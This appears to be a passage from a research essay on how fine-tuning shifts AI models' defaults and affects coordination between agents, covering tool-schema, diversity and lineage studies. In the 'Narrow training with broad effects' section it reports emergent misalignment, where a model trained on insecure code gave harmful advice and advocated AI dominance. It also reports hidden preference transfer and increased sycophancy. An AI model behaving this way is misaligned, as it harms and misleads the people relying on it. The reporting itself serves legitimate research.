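Mixed pairs can also fail for reasons unrelated to coming from different developers. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) paired copies of the same model on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents worked on separate machines and could message each other at any time, but couldn't see each other's changes. The researchers then merged the changes and tested both features.

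Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the two-feature tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. A low score for two different models on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that their conventions clash, unless researchers also test each model with a copy of itself.

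Messages took up to 20% of the agents' steps and didn't significantly improve their success rate, but they helped the agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the changes conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Code that merges cleanly can still fail, though. In one case, the agents carefully divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use.

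To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read through 50 failed attempts.

| Main cause | Share of failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent explained its work, but its partner acted as if that work didn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents left out information or didn't answer questions |

None of these categories is mainly about conventions. "Expectation" here means keeping track of what a partner has already explained, not predicting what a stranger would choose by default. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives an example. One agent warned its partner that adding a certain section of code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and did so.

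Some failures involved incompatible designs, which copies of the same model can produce when a task has several reasonable solutions. But better prompts helped only slightly, and Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is part of the problem. Models learn to distrust claims they can't check, which protects them from users who try to mislead them. On these tasks, though, an agent has to rely on its partner's description of changes it can't see. If this explanation is right, training can make models worse partners even when it changes all of them in the same way.

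## Fine-tuning a model to one set of tools

Companies often fine-tune a model on the tools it will use in its deployment. The form of a tool call is a convention, because many names and arrangements of arguments would work equally well as long as the model and the software use the same one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, studied ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores in which moving to a drawer could take any of three forms:

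| Schema | Call that moves the agent to drawer 1 |
|---|---|
| v1.0 | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| v1.1 | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| v2.0 | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The v2.0 tool also opens and closes containers, so the model has to choose the operation with the `action` argument. If the software expects v2.0 and the model writes `Go`, the model gets an error message and doesn't move.

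Researchers can change a tool's conventions without changing the task, which is hard to do with a partner's conventions. They can fine-tune a model on one tool schema and test it on another that gives access to the same actions. The new schema could be harder to use, so they also need to test the model on it before fine-tuning.

### Same actions, different scores

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the term schema bias for systematic differences in a model's performance across schemas that give access to the same actions. They built a simulated environment with 168 operations in 12 areas, such as home heating and calendars, and rewrote its schema in nine ways.

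The original schema includes a tool for setting a thermostat, with arguments for the zone, mode and temperature. Merging combines this tool with the other heating functions, and the model specifies the function it wants in an extra argument. Splitting replaces it with narrower tools, such as one for heating and one for cooling. Four of the rewritings only change a tool's name, its descriptions, or the order or nesting of its arguments. The remaining three spread one action over several calls. In the transaction version, for example, the model opens a transaction, enters each setting separately and then commits them all. In the lookup version, it first requests a code for the zone, and in the discovery version, it first requests the list of functions.

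Together with the original, these rewritings made 32 schemas. Liu and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on all of them and two closed models on 13 of them, using the same 2,748 requests each time. An attempt succeeded only if the model carried out exactly the right actions. Success rates ranged from zero to 97% depending on the schema. Gemma 4 12B succeeded on 79% of requests with the original schema but on none when each area's functions were combined into a single tool. When that tool's arguments were arranged differently, the model lost only 3 percentage points.

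Newer models were less sensitive but still affected. The Qwen3.5 models lost less than 7 points with one merged schema but about 60 with another that nested the arguments. Scores for the closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, varied by 32 points. Reordering arguments or removing descriptions made little difference to any open model in this environment.

Many of the failures came from the Qwen3 models' habit of calling a function directly instead of naming it in the extra argument, as the merged schema required. When the software carried out these calls instead of rejecting them, success rose by 38 points for Qwen3-4B and 69 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, bringing both close to their scores with the original schema.

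Some habits with tools come from pretraining. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, found that small models often call plausible tools that aren't in the schema. The researchers had each model suggest names from a description of each tool, and renaming the tools to fit its most consistent suggestions reduced these errors by 80%. A model therefore already has default names for tools before it is fine-tuned on a company's tools.

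### Training on one schema or several

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, using either the original schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas. They compared supervised fine-tuning on correct calls with reinforcement learning that rewarded the right actions. The table shows success rates in percent. The mixture included every schema in the table except the last.

| Schema in the test | Untrained | Supervised, original only | Supervised, mixture | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, mixture |
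|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 79 | 69 | 82 | 81 |
| Merged | 36 | 47 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| Transaction | 28 | 18 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Lookup | 77 | 64 | 73 | 83 | 88 |
| Discovery | 7 | 2 | 74 | 13 | 75 |
| Split by numeric range | 76 | 67 | 69 | 81 | 81 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the original schema slightly raised the model's score with that schema but lowered it with several others. The largest drop, from 66% to 40%, came with a schema that merged the functions in each area and showed the model all 12 areas at once. A company that tested the model only on its own tools would see the small improvement and miss these losses.

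Reinforcement learning on the original schema didn't lower any of the 12 scores that Liu and colleagues compared. But when they used it to train the model only on transactions, without a KL penalty, the model's score with the lookup schema fell from 77% to 63%.

The supervised results also varied a lot between runs. After training on the mixture, success with the original schema ranged from 42% to 84% across four random seeds. Some of the damage may have come from the templated requests in the training data, since the test requests were conversational. In a separate comparison with 500 training examples, rewriting their requests in everyday language raised average success from 45% to 68%.

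The KL penalty can preserve defaults that strangers share, but it can also keep a model from learning an unfamiliar convention. With an earlier mixture that included the discovery schema, reinforcement learning raised success with that schema to 75% without the penalty but only to 25% with a small one.

Liu and colleagues' results show that training can improve performance with a schema absent from the training data, so their conclusion that it repairs performance only with schemas in that data is too strong. Supervised fine-tuning on transactions alone raised success with the merged schema from 37% to 75%. In one reinforcement learning run, also on transactions alone, success with the discovery schema rose from 7% to 49%. When the software executed invalid calls during training instead of rejecting them, success with the discovery schema reached only 8%. Having calls rejected during training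 may therefore teach a model to attend more closely to the schema it is given.

The benefits had limits. Liu and colleagues trained another version of the model on seven kinds of schema change and tested it on changes it hadn't seen.

| Change in the test | Change in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Changes used in training | +14.6 |
| New combinations of those changes | +8.8 |
| A stronger version of one of them | +11.2 |
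| New ways to split or merge tools | −2.4 |
| New ways to organize tools by area | +1.2 |

On existing benchmarks with rewritten tools, the model trained on the mixture with reinforcement learning gained an average of 3.0 points with schemas from its training and 0.3 with schemas it hadn't trained on. Training on several conventions therefore didn't prepare it for every new one. However, researchers also use mixtures as a more general remedy. For example, *ClawGym II* (2026) trains one model through two different harnesses.

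### A large drop can still leave a gain

Kim and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on 3,553 household tasks, always with tool schema v1.0. They then tested the models on 274 other tasks with v1.0 and two other schemas, v1.1 and v2.0. Schema v1.1 renames the 13 tools and their arguments, and v2.0 also groups the tools into five.

They repeated this with three harnesses. The basic one gives one line about each tool. The intermediate one also lists the tools the agent can use at each step. The detailed one adds fuller descriptions and a reminder of what the agent is carrying. The table gives success rates in percent for the larger model (7 billion parameters). GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and GiGPO is a variant that also gives credit for individual steps.

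| Harness | Training | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Basic | GRPO | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| Basic | GiGPO | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| Intermediate | None | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| Intermediate | GRPO | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| Intermediate | GiGPO | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| Detailed | None | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Detailed | GRPO | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| Detailed | GiGPO | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

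With the basic harness, the agent trained with GiGPO scored 47.8 points lower on v2.0 than on v1.0, but still 19.7 points higher than the untrained model. The agent trained with GRPO fell to 2.7%, which is 10.8 points below the untrained model, so training had made it worse at using the new schema.

Such harm was uncommon among the 12 agents that Kim and colleagues trained this way across both model sizes. On v1.1, all 12 did better than the corresponding untrained model. On v2.0, ten did better, one did about the same and one did worse. Still, the agents often lost much of the benefit of training. The larger model trained with GiGPO kept 27% of its v1.0 gain on v2.0 with the basic harness, compared with 58% with the detailed one.

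The agent trained with GiGPO and the basic harness invented calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, which belong to neither schema, rather than simply keeping `Go`, and 81% of its calls on v2.0 were invalid. With the detailed harness, 96% of calls had a valid form, although about a third of these were for actions the agent couldn't take at that moment. Kim and colleagues recommend training with a more informative harness. But their agents also had the extra information during the test, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from training with it.

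A model can also learn to depend on details that nobody thinks of as a convention. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a small model to use web pages, then reversed the order of the input fields containing the task, the page's state and the available actions. The best action in every situation stayed the same, but the success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. The drop alone doesn't show whether the model ended up worse than before training.

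### Which name the model prefers

A failed call shows that a model didn't follow the new schema, but it doesn't show which name the model would use if both were valid. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by offering two names for each action, the one from training and a synonym. This is close to the "pick" instruction in the focal point experiments, because either choice works.

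The researchers fine-tuned several models on successful runs through the tasks, then divided how often each model used the name from training by how often it used the synonym. A ratio of 1 means no preference. The size of the shift after training depended on both the model and the task. In ALFWorld, the ratio rose from 0.99 to 4.37 for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.02 to 1.13 for Qwen3-14B. In a set of simulated science tasks, it rose to 7.69 for the Gemma model and 3.94 for the Qwen model. In the word game Wordle, it stayed close to 1 for every model.

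Such a shift would matter if two models had to choose the same name without conferring. Suppose one company's training makes its model favor "go to" over "navigate to" by odds of 4.37 to 1, and another company's training makes its model favor "navigate to" by the same odds. Each model would match a copy of itself about 70% of the time, but the two models would match each other only about 30% of the time. If neither model had a preference, any pair would match half the time.

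When Gu and colleagues changed "go to" to "navigate to", some trained agents also kept using the old name even after repeated error messages, which untrained agents almost never did. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in ALFWorld from 46% to 51% with the original names but lowered it from 47% to 36.5% with synonyms. In an online shopping task, training raised the same model's score from 10.8 to 86.4 with the original names and from 13.3 to 80.4 with synonyms, so most of the gain carried over.

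A model that scores low with new tools may still be able to do the task. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning What vs. Learning How* by separating practice at the task from practice with the interface. They gave Qwen3-4B examples of solved tasks that used other harnesses, and it scored 8.5% on a tool-use benchmark. It scored 32.5% after practice with the benchmark's own harness, using instructions that spelled out every step. With both kinds of practice it scored 58.8%, so what it learned about the tasks was far more useful once it could also work the interface.

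The same experiments support Liu and colleagues' finding that results differ by training method. Supervised fine-tuning with one harness sometimes reduced success with another harness to nearly zero, while reinforcement learning caused no substantial loss.

### How tools differ from partners

A model can read a tool's schema in its prompt, whereas a stranger's convention is usually not written down. Failing with a new tool is therefore a worrying sign, because the prompt showed the model how the tool works. Sometimes, though, the model only needed a clearer explanation. When Liu and colleagues added one sentence about how to call the tools, untrained Qwen3-4B's score rose from 36% to 64% with the merged schema and from 7% to 52% with the discovery schema. But a similar sentence about transactions raised its score only from 28% to 34%.

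Tools also tolerate fewer mistakes than many partners would. A person or another language model would probably understand `GoTo("countertop 1")`, while ordinary software rejects it. Performance improved greatly when Liu and colleagues' software accepted calls in the wrong form, which shows how much a flexible partner might recover. But the partner has to be able to work out the intended meaning. In Cat & Dog, even a partner willing to adapt can't tell from a light which animal it stands for.

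A tool doesn't predict what the model will do. Its schema is fixed, so the model only has to learn one convention. These experiments can show that training has changed a model's defaults or made it slower to adjust after an error, but they don't test how it reasons about a partner.

The experiments also do not show whether training on tools changes choices that have nothing to do with tools. A model that has learned to write `Go` instead of `NavigateTo` may choose the same landmark or day of the week as it did before training.

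## Does fine-tuning shift defaults outside its own task?

No published experiment appears to have tested premises 2 and 3 directly. The focal point and Cat & Dog experiments used models as their developers released them, and the tool experiments didn't give the fine-tuned models a partner. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model for different deployments, such as customer support and accounting, and ask them to match each other's answers to questions unrelated to either job. Researchers would then compare how often these copies matched with how often two copies without the fine-tuning did.

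The evidence is indirect because most of it concerns shifted defaults, and very little concerns reasoning about a partner or adjusting to one.

### Separately fine-tuned players

The closest experiment is in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025). They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to play classic two-player games, such as the stag hunt and Chicken, in which each driver wants to stay on course while the other swerves. The training rewarded correct answers about payoffs and best replies, and favored joint outcomes in which neither player could do better by changing only their own move. Trained pairs reached such outcomes much more often than untrained pairs, which rarely did. When a game had two such outcomes, trained pairs tended to settle on one.

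The researchers then paired players from independent training runs with each other and with the original model. Both kinds of pair still reached the intended outcomes, so separate fine-tuning did not make these players incompatible.

However, the players exchanged two rounds of messages before choosing, which could have hidden any clash between their defaults. In Chicken, where messages alone hadn't been enough, another model also added instructions to the players' prompts. Every run used the same training objectives, and the players were tested on the same games they had trained on. The results suggest that the fine-tuned players could still reason about an unfamiliar partner, at least with some help, but they don't show whether the players' choices changed outside the games.

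### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. According to *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), the model then gave harmful advice and advocated AI dominance on tasks unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It shows how far the effects of narrow training can spread, though harmful advice isn't a coordination failure.

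*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad effect disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them. The paper identifies a set of directions in the model's internal activations that seem to represent this kind of author and that exist before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If a model uses the same representation of its author for every prompt, changing that representation can affect answers on any topic.

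Harmless training data can have similar effects. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were in the 19th century on other topics too. Its default answers when asked to name a city, date or invention would presumably differ from its base model's.

These effects are hard to predict. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples appeared to reverse it almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment can also change substantially when researchers score the same outputs with a different judge or threshold. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some questions elicited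 much more misalignment than others, and that a model's activations before the narrow training helped predict which ones would.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) comes closer to the choices strangers have to make, because it tested whether fine-tuning changed how much a model favored particular items, including pandas and New York City. Training data that looked harmless but carried a hidden bias increased the preference for the intended item, while normal data caused no large shift. The analysis treated changes below a threshold as no change, so small shifts could still have occurred. One model, Qwen3-14B, favored New York City less after training on either kind of data. If two companies' fine-tunes both lose the same preference, they may still match each other, but they would match the base model less often.

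A model can also pick up another model's preferences from training data that contains no meaningful trace of them, as Cloud and colleagues found. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that this requires the two models to share a base or already behave alike. A company that trains its model on the outputs of another fine-tuned model could therefore make the two more compatible without intending to.

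More ordinary fine-tuning also shifts defaults. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote first replies 71 characters longer on average. On a ten-point scale, they scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking. But models that other companies train on similar preferences would probably shift the same way.

### What training leaves alone

Other studies measure whether a model keeps its earlier abilities when it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained dozens of versions with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

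Reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task while barely changing its scores on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, especially after training on mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain why they caused less forgetting.

The researchers found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's answers moved on the new task alone:

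$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. Compared with the KL penalty, the two models have swapped places, so the average is over the original model's answers. A curve based on this measure explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a smaller experiment with images.

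The image experiment closely resembles a choice between conventions. A small network saw a handwritten digit and had to indicate whether it was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. For an even digit, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Supervised fine-tuning taught the network one arbitrary way of choosing among them, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer. The network trained with reinforcement learning forgot less about a separate task, recognizing clothes.

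Reinforcement learning has this advantage because the model learns from its own answers. If it already answers 4 for most even digits, it is mostly rewarded for answering 4, so training does little to move it toward 8. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the model already tended to answer.

Two companies that use reinforcement learning may therefore stay closer to their shared base model, and so to each other, than two that train on examples in their own house styles. But the benchmarks for the language models mostly have right answers, so they measure competence. A model could keep the same scores after fine-tuning and still change its defaults, such as which city it names when there is no right answer.

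A low-rank adapter also doesn't guarantee that changes stay within the task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training sets 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The adapter changes the layer's output for an input $h$ by $B(Ah)$, which always points along the same line. If $Ah$ is large for most inputs, the adapter affects most of what the model does.

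*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites experiments in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. The effects of full fine-tuning can even spread less than those of an adapter. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a study in which the hidden transfer of preferences disappeared when researchers trained all the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that neither the size of the weight changes nor the rank of the updates reliably predicted forgetting.

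Reinforcement learning caused more noticeable losses in a study of agents. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and laboratory experiments in SciWorld. The model had already received supervised fine-tuning on examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

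| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training greatly improved performance in the training environment and lowered it by 1.9 to 8.0 percentage points in all the others. The starting skills were weak and some were recently learned, which may have made them easier to lose than the abilities Shenfeld and colleagues tested.

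The earlier supervised fine-tuning made some skills less vulnerable to later training and others more vulnerable. Without the supervised stage, training in Sokoban cut the WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.0%. After the supervised stage, the same training cut it only from 38.3% to 34.0%. Training in WebShop had little effect on Sokoban without the supervised stage, but after that stage it cut the Sokoban success rate from 14.1% to 9.0%. Sokoban was the only environment missing from the supervised examples. A developer's training might similarly protect the defaults it covers and make others more fragile.

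Shifted defaults, weaker skills or slower recovery from mistakes could each explain these losses. The environments contain no partner, so the study doesn't test how well a model reasons about one.

### Narrower answers that point the same way

Training after pretraining narrows a model's answers, which helps strangers coordinate if different models narrow toward the same answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The final reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the final model that answers directly kept 34%. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

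The narrowing depended on the training data as well as the method. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples from only two other models removed 62% of the original variety. A further supervised stage with examples from more sources restored some of it. Some of the narrowing reflects fewer wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

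Karouzos and colleagues measured variety within each model, so their results show that copies of one model should match more often, but not whether different models will. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) gives a reason to expect that related models will also match more often. It found that answers from OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models had already become much more alike after supervised fine-tuning. With suitable prompts, the base models also converged on the answers that fine-tuned models prefer. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens preferences from pretraining, two fine-tunes of one base model will tend to narrow toward the same answers.

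Models from different developers also resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured their similarity. Among the 25 models in the main analysis, average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word.

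However, answers to the same request will be similar even if they contain different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) estimated that pairs of such answers have a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in their study exceeded it two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

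For coordination, counting how often models make the same choice is more useful. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so two of these answers drawn at random would have about a 72% chance of both using the river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human partner might well choose it too.

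Answers about time were unusually uniform. Across all 12 topics in the study, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers the researchers could classify. This share fell to about 35% when the prompt asked the model to avoid clichés or to avoid what other models would choose. A company could therefore make its model match strangers less often by telling it to be original, without any fine-tuning.

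Agreement between models also seems to be increasing. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out. The typical agreement score was 0.093 for two models and 0.040 for two readers. For two models, the score rose from 0.056 among those from 2024 to 0.178 among those from 2026. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but levelled off at about the score for two readers.

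The trend may be less favorable for human strangers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well models matched human behavior before and after post-training. The base versions did better in almost every comparison, and their lead over the instruction-tuned versions grew across generations of Qwen. Developers' post-training can thus make models more like one another and less like people.

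These studies all concern shifts in defaults, and they mostly tested general-purpose assistants, which developers train for similar purposes. A model trained to underwrite insurance and one trained to write advertisements might be less likely to converge. Even general-purpose models are less similar on some measures of writing style.

### What fine-tunes keep from their base model

The best evidence on which way defaults shift comes from an experiment that swapped the fine-tuning data of two models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently. Models that shared fine-tuning data should resemble each other if that data determined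 the biases, while models that shared a base should do so if pretraining did.

The researchers used a silhouette score to measure how well each grouping fit. A score near 0 means models are no closer to their own group than to the other, and a score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by training data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. The base model therefore mattered more than the training data, although the groups still overlapped a lot at 0.104. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

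Fine-tuning nevertheless changed the biases. One is the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero. After fine-tuning on their original datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The base model largely determined which way fine-tuning moved this default.

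This supports premise 2 but weakens premise 3 for fine-tunes of the same base model, because their defaults may change a lot and still change in similar ways. When the base models differ, training on the same data can make their defaults less alike. But both datasets were broad collections of instructions, and data from a single deployment might shift particular choices more.

Other comparisons within and across lineages give a similar picture:

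- In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025), fine-tuned text classifiers gave the same answer slightly more often if they shared a pretrained model. Sharing training examples made almost no difference.
- *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how models distribute attention over the words in a document. Agreement was 0.968 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but 0.788 between models with the same architecture from different labs.
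- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that independently fine-tuned models have similar internal directions associated with misalignment, so even unintended broad changes may run in parallel.

Models that are similar internally may still choose different options. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes a trait that researchers could detect in a model's activations even on prompts where the trait didn't show in its behavior.

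Some differences between lineages may start before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed meaningless strings of tokens to untrained models and found that each model favored certain tokens that depended on its random seed. Traces of these preferences lasted through training, clearly enough to distinguish models that differed only in their seed. Fine-tunes of the same base model inherit the same traces, but it isn't clear whether the traces influence choices on meaningful prompts.

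A shared ancestor probably helps less as fine-tuning continues. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers repeatedly and found that their similarity to the original fell with each round, though it remained detectable after several. The number of rounds mattered more than whether the new data came from the same domain. If language models behave similarly, repeatedly retraining a model for one deployment could gradually remove defaults it once shared with strangers, even if no single round changes much.

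## Does a growing variety of fine-tunes create a hazard?

A thousand fine-tunes that all follow one convention coordinate as well as copies of a single model do. For premise 4, the number of fine-tunes therefore matters less than how agents divide among conventions. Suppose that a share $s_c$ of the agents in a large population follows convention $c$. Two agents that meet at random then match with probability

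$$M = \sum_c s_c^2.$$

This is the self-match formula, with shares of a population in place of one model's probabilities.

| How the agents divide | Match probability |
|---|---|
| All follow one convention | 1.00 |
| 90% follow one convention and 10% another | 0.82 |
| Two equal groups | 0.50 |
| Half follow one convention, the rest divide equally among 50 others | 0.26 |
| Ten equal groups | 0.10 |

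The population with 51 conventions does better than the one with ten, because half of its agents still agree.

The averages hide large differences between agents. With a 90/10 split, an agent in the larger group matches 90% of the partners it meets, while an agent in the smaller group matches only 10%. A company with an unusual fine-tune would see its agents fail with most partners, while most other companies would see few failures.

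The harm also depends on how often agents meet, how many mismatches they repair in time and what the others cost. If $n$ is the number of meetings, $r$ the share of mismatches repaired and $L$ the loss from each of the rest, the expected harm is

$$H = n\,(1-M)\,(1-r)\,L.$$

Suppose agents with a 90/10 split meet a million times a year, repair 95% of their mismatches and lose $10 on each of the rest. They would have 180,000 mismatches, fail to repair 9,000 and lose $90,000. If they met ten times as often, they would lose $900,000, even if nobody released another fine-tune.

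### More fine-tunes, built on fewer families

Most open models are on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,556,240 models there on February 3, 2026, and 741,419 links from a model to one it was built on. By August the number of models had reached 2.96 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

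These links overstate the number of fine-tunes because they include merged models and quantized (compressed) copies. Counts for a single family vary with the definition. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August figure of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with about 180 to 210 more each day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 Qwen models that people had only converted to a file format for running models locally.

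*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a stricter count. It tracked about 1,500 major language models and included only derivatives with more than five downloads, leaving out copies repackaged for local use. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

The number of fine-tunes has grown while their ancestry has become more concentrated. If every model family had its own convention and every derivative kept it, two random derivatives from August 2024, when Meta led with 44%, would match at most 40% of the time. Two from February 2026 would match between 49% and 53% of the time. Real families contain many different base models, and fine-tuning can change what they pass on, so this comparison shows only the direction of the effect. Even so, agreement can increase as the number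 of fine-tunes grows.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied family trees covering 1.86 million models and found that models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent. This fits the evidence that fine-tunes of one base model often change in similar ways. However, the study compared metadata and written descriptions, so the models' behavior might not follow the same pattern.

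Repeated fine-tuning may gradually remove what a model inherited. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 7% of downloads go to models that have been through at least two rounds of derivation, so this concern applies to a small share of downloads.

### Uploaded models and agents that meet

Most uploaded models hardly matter for coordination, because few people use them. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of the site's models account for 99.2% of downloads. Wang and colleagues found that only 57,414 models, or 2.24%, were linked to a public application on the site. Many of these applications are demonstrations, and few would ever negotiate with another company's agent.

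Public counts also omit agents that companies run privately. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and then use that copy on a large scale. If the company fine-tunes its copy and never uploads the result, none of these figures include the fine-tuned model.

There is some evidence that companies build on each other's open models. Most American models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters started from Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. Rai reports that Alibaba also offers Qwen to business customers through its cloud service, in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa.

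The shares in the population formula should reflect how often each kind of agent meets others, which can differ greatly from its share of uploads. Lambert and Brand report that Qwen was by far the most popular starting point for derivatives, but that on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi handled the most text among open models in January 2026, with 31.1% and 27.2%.

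None of these figures measures how often agents from different companies deal with each other. A fine-tune that handles insurance claims might only talk to customers and query its own company's database. Premise 4's claim that differing fine-tunes are multiplying is well supported. Its further claim that they increasingly have to coordinate with each other is plausible, but testing it would require different data, such as logs of agents' contacts with outside agents.

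### What protocols and prompts leave open

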